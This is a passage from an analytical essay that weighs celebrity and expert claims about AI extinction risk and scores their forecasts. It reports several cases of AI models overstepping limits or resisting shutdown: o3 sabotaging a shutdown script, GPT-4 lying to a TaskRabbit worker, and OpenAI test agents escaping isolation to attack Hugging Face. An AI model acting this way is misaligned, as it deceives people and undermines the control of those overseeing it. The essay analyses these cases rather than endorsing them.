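Experiments with real systems are also ambiguous. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to work through some problems and to allow itself to be shut down if necessary. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour vanished when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, which suggests confusion about the instructions more than any wish to survive. But Russell's robot has no wish to survive either. It disables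 the switch only to finish its job, and o3 seems to have done much the same.

Russell's reply refutes the claim that only an evolved drive could make a machine seek power. It does not show that any particular system will seek power, and his own work suggests engineers might prevent this by making machines uncertain about human preferences. Nobody has yet shown how to build that uncertainty reliably into a large language model.

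### Will engineers build in the safety?

Pinker's stronger defence is that engineers will do this work as a matter of course. In an interview quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he considered a machine that made paperclips and ignored every other goal, including not turning people into paperclips. He called such a machine "artificially stupid" and said that no technologically sophisticated society would ever invent it and give it power. In *Enlightenment Now* he complained that doomsday stories depend on people being brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to hand over control without testing it. He wrote that real technology develops in small steps, and engineers test and adjust it as they go.

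The phrase "artificially stupid" conflicts with Pinker's own definition of intelligence. If intelligence is skill in reaching goals, and the goals come from somewhere else, a machine that makes paperclips brilliantly at our expense is not stupid. It might understand exactly what people want without having the goal of providing it, as a con man understands his victims.

Pinker's claim about society does not have this problem, because it concerns engineers rather than machines. He supported it with Russell's remark that civil engineers never talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Russell had meant this as a criticism of AI researchers, who did not yet treat safety as part of the job. The two debated the question on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020. Russell's best reply is that bridges stay up because engineers spent generations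 worrying about why they fell and governments made the resulting standards compulsory, so Pinker's example depends on the kind of worry he argues against.

Russell has the stronger argument, and later events have supported it. Pinker relied on testing, but the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 began in a test, and xAI added a basic safeguard to Grok's image editing only after a scandal. Pinker also left out a major factor, competition. AI companies can lose the market by taking another year, while bridge builders usually don't.

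Pinker also distrusts prophecies of doom in general. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he described pessimists who, when forced to admit that people live longer and safer lives, say that humanity is like the man who falls off a roof and calls out "So far so good" at each floor. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to be sceptical of the next warning, but that warning still needs to be examined.

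One of Steven Pinker's arguments has held up better than the others. He argued in *Enlightenment Now* that more intelligence cannot solve every problem, because much knowledge comes only from testing ideas against the world. On this view, a machine could not become omniscient overnight just by thinking. This weakens scenarios in which an AI takes over within days, but it does little against a slower loss of control, since a system would not need to be omniscient to outmanoeuvre the people supervising it.

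Pinker has no known stake in an AI company, but he has a thesis to defend, because he has written two books arguing that life is getting better.

### "I can unplug AI!"

Tyson, who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and hosts the podcast *StarTalk*, was once more relaxed than Pinker. In 2017 he told Rowe, in *The world's most famous scientist on why we shouldn't fear the robots*, that he was "completely fearless" about AI. He pointed out that computers had already beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and flew aeroplanes, yet civilisation had not collapsed. He expected people to keep building computers for particular tasks rather than humanoid robots cleverer than themselves. He laughed at Musk's fear that AI would turn people into pets and said, "I can unplug AI!"

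Bill Nye, the television science presenter, made a similar argument on *StarTalk*. According to Raw Story's *Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson laugh off fears of robot uprising*, he said that computers run on electricity and that somebody has to shovel the coal. Tyson replied that the machines would control the power grid and would not wait for anyone to plug them in.

The off switch has other weaknesses. People have to notice the danger in time to use it, and a capable system would have a reason to hide its intentions. Software can also run in many places at once. Even if people know where every copy is, they may not dare to switch off a system that runs their hospitals and payments. The physicist Michio Kaku has suggested fitting robots with a chip that shuts them down if they have murderous thoughts. That would be useful if engineers could recognise such thoughts inside a machine, but doing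 so is one of the hard parts of the alignment problem.

Tyson made a more careful argument in an interview reported in We Got This Covered's *So You Compartmentalize It*. He said people should limit each AI to a handful of tasks, just as "you don't give the coffee maker control over your car". The world would be much safer if everyone followed this rule. But AI companies now sell agents that can use a customer's email, files and web browser, because customers will pay for an assistant that does many things. Tyson's rule is a good proposal for regulators, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss the risk while companies aren't following it.

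### Chatbots without minds

In March 2023 Chomsky wrote an essay for The New York Times, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI at a technology company. They argued that a mind does more than predict. Someone who has watched many apples fall can predict that the next one will, but someone who understands gravity can also explain why it falls and what would have happened under other conditions. Children learn a grammar from very few examples, which Chomsky had long taken as evidence that the brain rules out most conceivable languages in advance. The three argued that a language model learns humanly possible and impossible languages equally well, so we cannot learn anything from it about how language works.

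Kaku made the popular version of this argument on CNN that August, calling chatbots glorified tape recorders that splice together snippets of what people have written on the web.

In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small language models on scrambled versions of English. The models learned these less well than ordinary English, which counts against one of Chomsky's examples. His essay also has limited bearing on extinction. He and his co-authors feared that machine learning would degrade science and ethics, and they were disturbed by ChatGPT's indifference to moral questions, but they never said that such systems were harmless.

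The essay is reassuring only if a machine must have a mind to be dangerous. Tyson raised this question at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, an annual public panel that he chairs. He doubted that a clever enough computer would become conscious, since scientists do not understand consciousness even in people. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, replied much as Sam Harris had, that consciousness might not matter. When a girl in the audience asked whether emotions might turn an AI against people, Max Tegmark told her that a machine could be dangerous without any, and that nobody would want to be chased by a heat-seeking missile.

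That reply succeeds. Chomsky's argument matters to the risk only if the lack of explanation also limits what these systems can do, so that no amount of data would make them better than people at science or strategy. Such a limit would be a reason for calm, but only about systems like those of 2023, and developers can change their methods. Chomsky is among the most influential linguists alive, which gives him authority on language. His theory also competes with the statistical approach behind chatbots, so he had more reason than most people to hope that approach would fail.

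### Tools, people and responsibility

In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, complained that believers in superintelligence treat what is only logically possible as something that might well happen. He thought that such talk distracted comfortable people from more urgent problems, and that human beings, not their technology, were and would remain the problem. He has since described AI as a new form of agency that needs no intelligence.

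Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, went further in his April 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *There Is No A.I.* He sees a chatbot as a way for people to collaborate, since it combines what many of them wrote. In his view, anyone who treats it as a creature forgets the writers and the company that runs it. He wants developers to trace each output back to the people whose work contributed most, and to pay them. He repeated the argument in *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, a 2026 episode of Tyson's podcast *StarTalk* (transcribed by Pangambam, 2026). Lanier does not rule out extinction. He thinks people might use the technology to drive one another mad until they can no longer cooperate well enough to survive.

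Floridi and Lanier are right that "the AI decided" is a bad excuse for a company, but people can be responsible for something they cannot control. Engineers who build a bad dam are to blame for the flood, although nobody can steer the water once the dam breaks. Many who warn of extinction also blame people. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti holds the AI companies responsible for deliberately building systems that would not be tools but "agents able to pursue their own objectives". When Floridi writes of agency without intelligence, he grants most of what Miotti's argument requires. The argument about responsibility is good advice on how to talk about today's products, but it gives no good reason to think the danger is unreal.

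Both men have had ties to the industry. Google appointed Floridi to an AI ethics board in 2019, then dissolved it about a week later. Lanier is open about working for Microsoft, though his plan to pay everyone whose writing trains a chatbot would probably cost the company money.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, is reassured for nearly the opposite reason. He published his argument in *Aeon* in 2012 and again in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection that also includes Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Deutsch holds that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He argues that a machine with that ability could also criticise its own goals, so a machine stuck with one fixed goal would not be generally intelligent. In his view, a generally intelligent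 machine would be a person with a person's rights, and trying to lock human values into it would be a kind of slavery that might well provoke a revolt. He would raise such machines much as people raise children.

This is a serious objection to some plans for controlling AI, and Floridi and Lanier have no answer to it if they are wrong about what machines can become. It is less successful as a reassurance. Someone who can question a goal will not necessarily arrive at a kind one, and plenty of intelligent people have held cruel beliefs all their lives. A society would also struggle to share power with persons who could copy themselves by the million. Even a system that isn't general in Deutsch's demanding sense could do enormous damage.

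### Andreessen's category error

Marc Andreessen co-wrote the first widely used web browser and runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, he answered it with the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it mistakes AI for a different kind of thing. He argued that living things fight for survival because evolution primed them to, whereas AI is maths and code that people build, own and control.

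Much of this repeats Pinker's argument, and Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample, since that robot is only maths and code. Saying that people control AI assumes the point in dispute. A guided missile also runs on maths and code and is owned by people, and it can still hit the wrong target.

Andreessen's complaint that the warnings are unscientific is a better argument. He asked what observation would prove them false, and nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting for it. His own prediction that AI will save the world is no easier to test. But people can test the steps that would lead to extinction, for instance by checking whether AI systems get around restrictions to finish a task.

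Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, offers a neater version of Andreessen's optimism. It claims that the argument becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", because AI could help to design vaccines or deflect an asteroid. These benefits are a strong reason to keep developing useful AI. But a machine powerful enough to save humanity would do so only if its goals were right, so the substitution doesn't solve the alignment problem. Much of the medical research may not need a superintelligence.

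Andreessen used the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers to question his opponents' motives. In the story, sincere believers campaigned to ban alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban. He thought the heads of AI companies who wanted regulation were the bootleggers. But his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot maker Character.AI three months earlier, and it reportedly held shares in OpenAI. It later invested in Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, and his firm is a main donor, along with Greg Brockman, to the political fund that campaigns against strict AI laws.

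Strict rules would cost him money, so his assurances deserve as much skepticism as a seller's warnings. He is less conflicted than an executive who warns about AI while building it, because his statements match his investments, but this also means his confidence has never required him to give anything up.

People have cited commercial interest to explain both reassurance and warnings about AI, so it is not much help in deciding which is true. At the 2018 museum debate, panelists from Google, IBM and the robot industry mostly thought general AI was too distant to worry about. Tegmark told them that academics in such debates always say "Yeah, this might happen", while company people say that everything will be fine. He quoted Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to understand something when your salary depends on not understanding it. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction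 statement, and critics attributed that to their salaries too.

### Tyson and others who changed their minds

In the spring of 2026, TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* accurately reported that Tyson now wanted an international treaty banning superintelligence. Tyson chaired the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) on 17 March, with Nate Soares and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the panellists. According to the transcript in the museum's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, Tyson said at the end that he had "to agree with Nate". He wanted ordinary AI to continue, including work on new medicines, but he said of AI that surpasses all human intelligence, "That branch of AI is lethal", and "No one should build it."

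Nine years earlier Tyson had thought nobody would build such a machine. As late as 2023, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt*, he was dismissing the idea of AI overlords and questioning whether the industry leaders who said "We should fear this" knew what they were talking about. He did not say at the museum what had changed his mind, but by then he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on his podcast. He had also spoken with Omohundro, who first set out the argument about shutdown, in StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*. In 2017 he had told Rowe that someone who hears an expert's warning can either study the subject or take the expert's word for it, and he seems eventually to have followed that advice.

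Tyson expected a treaty to work because of what happened in the Cold War. He argued that the superpowers negotiated because they realised that a nuclear war would kill everybody. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because both sides had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all. Tyson expected countries to negotiate as the dangers became "more and more real", but that might be too late for a technology that nobody could recall.

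He sounded milder in September, when a reporter asked him about the latest warnings from AI insiders. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reports him saying that AI carries a "risk of taking us all over" but also does a great deal of good, and that it needs guardrails at the "edge". TMZ did not report him repeating his call for a ban, which would go further than guardrails. But in March he had also wanted to keep most AI, so this was probably a change of emphasis rather than a second change of mind.

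Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind is more telling because he had studied the subject for most of his life. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long believed that machines were very far from human thought. In a 2023 interview he said that recent systems had shaken his core beliefs, and he feared that AI would soon leave people as far behind as people leave cockroaches. He was giving up a position he had defended in public for decades, and he had nothing to sell, though his distress is not itself an argument.

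Not all of these thinkers have become more worried about AI. Bostrom, whose book set off the first famous warnings, said in late 2023 that fear of AI might now go too far, and that it would be a tragedy if people never developed advanced AI. Pinker was still unconvinced of the danger when he talked to Michael Shermer in 2026. Deutsch still denies that chatbots are people, but he may be open to persuasion. In September 2025, Sam Altman asked him to imagine a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said he thought this would convince him.

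## How accurate have famous people been about AI?

Deutsch told Altman in advance what would convince him, so people will be able to check whether he keeps his word. Most famous people have said vaguer things about AI, and the press has often made them sound more definite. A fair check starts with the speaker's exact words, the date, any deadline, and what had happened by then. A claim is open until there is enough evidence to call it true or false. It is misquoted if the version most people heard differs significantly from the original.

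Nobody can check the claim that AI will cause human extinction in this way. It seldom has a deadline, and no one would be left to mark it true. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is compatible with either outcome. But people can check forecasts of what machines will do, statements about what they cannot do, and the evidence that speakers cite. This is how some well-known claims stood in December 2026:

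| Speaker and date | Side | Claim | Deadline | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, 1994 | Dismisser | Gardeners, receptionists and cooks will keep their jobs for decades | None exact | Mostly true |
| Elon Musk, November 2014 | Warner | Risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | November 2024 | False |
| Stephen Hawking, May 2015 | Warner | Computers will overtake humans within 100 years | 2115 | Open |
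| Elon Musk, June 2017 | Warner | AI will match people at every task around 2030 to 2040 | 2040 | Open, and misquoted |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, 2017 | Dismisser | People will keep building computers for particular tasks | None | False |
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | Warner | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in under five years | July 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk, mid-2022 | Warner | AGI will most likely arrive by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
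| Noam Chomsky and co-authors, March 2023 | Dismisser | Chatbots may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | None | False |
| Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, March 2023 | Warner | Half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar | None | Misquoted |
| The same three, March 2023 | Warner | Humans might no longer run the US presidential race | 2028 | Open |
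| Michio Kaku, August 2023 | Dismisser | Chatbots only splice together what people have written | None | False |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | Warner | AI will be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | False |
| Yuval Noah Harari, 2024 | Warner | GPT-4 decided for itself how to trick a worker | None | True about the lie, false about the rest |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | Warner | AI will be superhuman at everything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
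| Elon Musk, November 2026 | Warner | Superintelligence has arrived | None | False |

### Musk's moving deadline

In November 2014 Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website where scientists discuss ideas, and deleted it minutes later. In the text reproduced in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". The headline was a prediction of killer robots within five years, although the comment did not mention robots. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written the comment but said he had meant it as a private email, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

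Musk may have meant only that a risk would exist by then, which nobody could disprove. Most readers took him to mean that something would happen, and by November 2024 no general AI system had done anything that fit that reading. He had also doubted that companies could stop bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet. A commenter in the online discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* replied that nothing from DeepMind would escape any time soon, which held true for at least ten years.

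Musk made his most cautious forecast in June 2017. Researchers at Oxford and Yale had asked AI experts when machines would do every task at least as well as people, and the experts answered around 2060. Musk tweeted "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Fox News reported that he expected machines to beat people at just about everything "by 2030", omitting the 2040 end of his range.

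Musk later made bolder predictions. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, though The Independent also quoted him as saying that this did not mean "everything goes to hell", only that things would get "unstable or weird". In 2022 he said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet against him (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*).

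In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year", provided there was enough electricity and hardware (The Irish Times, 2024). That condition does not excuse the forecast, because he said in the same interview that the chip shortage was easing (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*).

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported that four months after Musk's deadline of the end of 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI systems still did not learn continuously from experience, lost track of information over long tasks, and sometimes made basic errors of logic. They already beat most people at many things, but Musk had forecast more than that.

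In January 2026 Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" (NDTV, 2026). In August he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had moved the date back by two years. The newer claim leaves out physical work, but Marcus is right that the deadline keeps moving. The deadline Musk gave in April 2024 was about 21 months away, and the one he gave in August 2026 was still 16 months away.

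Musk's predicted date for AI smarter than all of humanity has moved more slowly. In March 2024 he predicted 2029, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. In January 2026 he told an interviewer he was "confident" it would happen by 2030 (Fortune, 2026), and in Davos the same month he said 2030 or 2031.

Marcus thinks Musk's forecasts err in a direction that raises the value of his companies. Morris points out that in April 2024 Musk was trying to raise billions for xAI, and that his dates for self-driving Teslas, a flight to Mars and the Cybertruck had also slipped. Self-interest may well explain some of this. But Musk's 2014 forecast was also too early, years before he had a chatbot to sell, so he may just be habitually optimistic about how fast engineers work, which makes his warnings sound more urgent and his products sound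 closer to release.

### People who gave few dates, or kept to one

Hawking mostly avoided this kind of error. At a London conference in May 2015, he said that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years, a prediction that could not be proven wrong until 2115. That October, he told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. This advice is somewhat at odds with his own prediction, though a 100-year limit allows for a lot of uncertainty.

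Sam Harris gave no date for superhuman AI in his 2016 talk and argued that the date did not matter, so he can't be judged right or wrong about timing. His forecast that people would keep improving their machines unless a catastrophe stopped them has held for ten years.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would match any person by 2029. He has kept that date ever since, which makes his forecast easier to score than Musk's. By his own account, experts invited to a Stanford conference on the forecast thought it would take 100 years.

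### Is a near miss a miss?

A warning can correctly predict the direction of AI progress but get the date wrong. Musk's defenders can say that AI has become far more capable since 2014, as he expected, and that being a few years off matters little given the size of the change. But by that standard, almost any late event can count as a success. Someone who predicts every year that machines will overtake people the next year will be right at most once, and the wrong predictions should still count against them.

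Forecasts are fairer to compare when they are about the same thing and were made at about the same time. In 2015 Andrew Ng thought evil AI might be a problem in hundreds of years. Reese, a technology writer who checked Musk's 2014 comment in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, thought the AI of films was "a century or more away". If machines match people at nearly everything in 2030, Musk's 2020 forecast will have been five years too early, the experts' 2060 will have been thirty years too late, and Reese will have been wrong by most of a century. If that happens in 2070, the experts will have been the closest.

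Some of the experts' smaller forecasts can already be checked. According to Fox News, experts in the survey that Musk responded to predicted that machines would write school essays better than people by 2026 and drive trucks better than people within ten years. ChatGPT was writing respectable school essays by the end of 2022, sooner than the experts expected. Driverless trucks are still rare, so the trucking forecast may prove too early.

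People inside the companies have recently moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and later that year said 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. That motive is honourable, but forecasts meant to get people's attention are less reliable than those meant only to be accurate.

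### Has it already happened?

These forecasts are hard to score partly because people keep changing what they are forecasting. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI "has slipped". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

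The AGI Society looked at results such as those from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar computer environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between steps. Depending on which score they choose, readers could conclude that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

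In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick had early access to the model, which read the code of two apps to work out how to control a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, then turned the keyboard into a games console on the first attempt. He said "almost" because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

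Musk's announcement on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived is premature, since superintelligence is a much higher standard than the one Mollick thought the best models narrowly missed. It also conflicts with Musk's August forecast that superhuman ability at everything digital was more than a year away. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that superintelligence had apparently arrived before a car that could drive itself everywhere. El Cronista gives Musk's adjective as both "unequivocal" and "undeniable", probably because someone translated his post into Spanish and back, so the article leaves his exact wording unclear.

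### The worker and the survey

Harari's best-known evidence about AI comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which the company described in a technical document in March 2023. A research group now called METR wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 answered that it was not and that it had a vision impairment.

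In *Nexus*, Harari acknowledges that people gave GPT-4 its goal but presents the model as working out for itself how to reach it. GPT-4 did lie to a TaskRabbit worker without being told to, but the testers' notes, which Melanie Mitchell examined, show much less initiative than Harari's account suggests. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit and asked the model to reason aloud before it answered the worker. Readers of *Nexus* would hardly guess from the anecdote that the testers concluded GPT-4 was ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself without help.

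The statistic in "The AI Dilemma" has a similar fault. On stage, Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. In the essay they wrote with Harari, this became half of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading A.I. companies". The source is a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group, which emailed about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 per cent, or 738 people, replied. Publishing at these conferences does not make someone a leading academic, and many people who do so have never worked for an AI company.

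Only part of the group was given some of the survey's questions. The speakers relied on one about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only 162 people answered it, with a median of 10 per cent. Another 149 answered a question about the same outcome from any future advance in AI, and their median was 5 per cent. The first median should not be higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Either the wording influenced people or the groups were too small to compare.

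The essay misdescribed its source, but it was not far wrong about researchers' opinions. Most of the respondents also answered a broader question, and 48 per cent of those gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least that chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the three speakers could have used these results to make nearly the same point accurately.

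### What chatbots supposedly cannot do

Chomsky and his co-authors made one easily tested prediction, that chatbots may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with John. Readers soon tried the sentence on ChatGPT and reported that it got the meaning right.

The broader claim was that such systems can predict but cannot explain. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, had already gone further, arguing that computers of the present kind would "never" write good poems, do philosophy or understand mathematics. Mathematics is the best test of these claims because people can check the answers regardless of what they think of the machine.

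On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof fails with ordinary numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, says it "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he is not yet expert in those parts.

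Outside checks matter because Alpöge's employer had sold shares to the public that same week. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in its file, but a person still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library did so within a day and certified the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem.

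The proof contradicts Kaku's description of chatbots as tape recorders, because nobody had written it for a machine to replay. Chomsky's view is easier to defend. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, noted that no human yet fully understands it, and a proof that nobody understands is a poor explanation. But Chomsky's complaint was about what the machine could do, so he would have to show that Claude doesn't understand the proof, not just that humans don't.

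Kaku also said that chatbots cannot tell truth from falsehood without human help, and this claim has proved more accurate. In September 2026, Marcus still listed making things up among chatbots' main failings. In the Riemann proof, too, separate software checked which steps were valid.

Sceptics who rely on lists of unsolved tasks have to keep them up to date. Marcus published ten challenges at the end of 2024 and wrote in September 2026 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. One is to master almost any new video game within hours, and another is to turn published proofs into a form that software can verify. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 already came close to meeting the first, and Claude's work two months later came close to meeting the second. Marcus can reasonably say that neither result matches his wording, but his count looks ungenerous.

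The best forecast by someone who dismisses AI risk concerned physical work. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker wrote that stock analysts and parole board members were in danger of being replaced by machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". He was least accurate about receptionists, since software now answers many phones. But 32 years later people still do the gardening and the cooking, and LeCun complained in November 2026 that robots still could not match an untrained eight-year-old. Pinker reasoned from which tasks machines did badly, and this was a better guide than a general feeling about how clever they might become.

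### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the famous warnings depend on the prediction that a capable system pursuing a goal will go beyond the limits its makers intended. For years the evidence came from laboratory exercises such as the one with TaskRabbit. That changed in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed on the 16th that it had been attacked between the 11th and the 13th. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, and moved to contain them.

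METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident confirms the prediction in a way that GPT-4's lie does not, because the goal was harmless, nobody asked the agents to attack a real company, and no researcher was carrying out their instructions by hand. Musk had also described this kind of event in 2014, when he worried about AI escaping into the internet, although the latest date he gave had passed 20 months before the incident and the agents were not superintelligences.

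This incident is not enough to support the larger claim that people could permanently lose control to such systems. The agents would have to be able to defeat serious attempts to stop them, and OpenAI seems to have contained these once it knew they were its own. To that extent Tyson's "I can unplug AI!" held up, although nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were involved until a week after the attack. The incident also counts against Harris's remark that people have only one chance to get the starting conditions right, because OpenAI got a bad result from a system too weak to cause a catastrophe and has had time to learn from it.

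How much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose two listeners start with a 20 per cent belief that the larger danger is serious, and both think that if it is, an incident like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now. The first always expected AI companies to have embarrassing accidents, and might put the chance at 50 per cent even if the danger is not serious. The incident should raise that listener's belief to about 31 per cent. The second trusted engineers to prevent such accidents, as Pinker did, and might put the chance at 10 per cent if the danger is not serious. That listener's belief should rise to about 69 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same event can change one sceptic's mind much more than another's.

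### Which way the errors lean

Famous people who warned about AI have mostly been wrong about timing, as when Musk expected too much too soon, while skeptics such as Tyson, Kaku and Chomsky have mostly underestimated what companies would build or what the machines could do. Mistakes about evidence have also tended to help the speaker's argument. Harari made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, and he and his co-authors made a survey look larger than it was. None of these mistakes required dishonesty, since striking anecdotes spread without their caveats, but a famous speaker's audience rarely looks for them.

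Newspapers add their own errors, which usually make a claim more frightening and more definite. They reported a deleted comment about risk as a claim about killer robots, and gave only the earliest date from a ten-year range.

A table like this cannot show which side is more accurate overall. Musk made seven of its fifteen claims, because he is famous and likes giving dates. Fame also favors striking statements, so people forget the dull forecasts that came true. An anonymous online archive, Boys Who Cried AI, collects failed predictions of advanced AI, including Musk's from 2020 and 2024. Its verdicts on those two are fair, but it collects failures by design, and someone could fill a similar archive with things people wrongly said computers would never do.

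A forecast for 2025 can be judged right or wrong in 2025, but a claim that machines will never do something can only be refuted or remain open, however sensible it was. Any list of claims with settled outcomes will therefore contain more failed dismissals than successful ones. Extinction warnings have the opposite problem, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, while each quiet year seems to count against the people warning.

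## Do famous voices change public opinion, and does their conduct harm the cause?

Whether a famous person changes public opinion about AI is a separate question from whether they are right. Researchers have measured celebrities' effect on votes, web searches and medical tests fairly well. They know much less about celebrities' effect on beliefs about AI, because most of the AI studies varied the warning without saying who gave it.

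### Oprah Winfrey's million votes

In May 2007, eight months before the first votes in the Democratic primary, the talk show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama for president. Her fans might have preferred him anyway, so counting how many voted for him would prove little. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, wanted a measure of her influence unrelated to politics, so they used her magazine's circulation in each county and, as a second measure, sales of her book club's books. Winfrey had never endorsed a candidate before, so her readers had no political reason to follow her.

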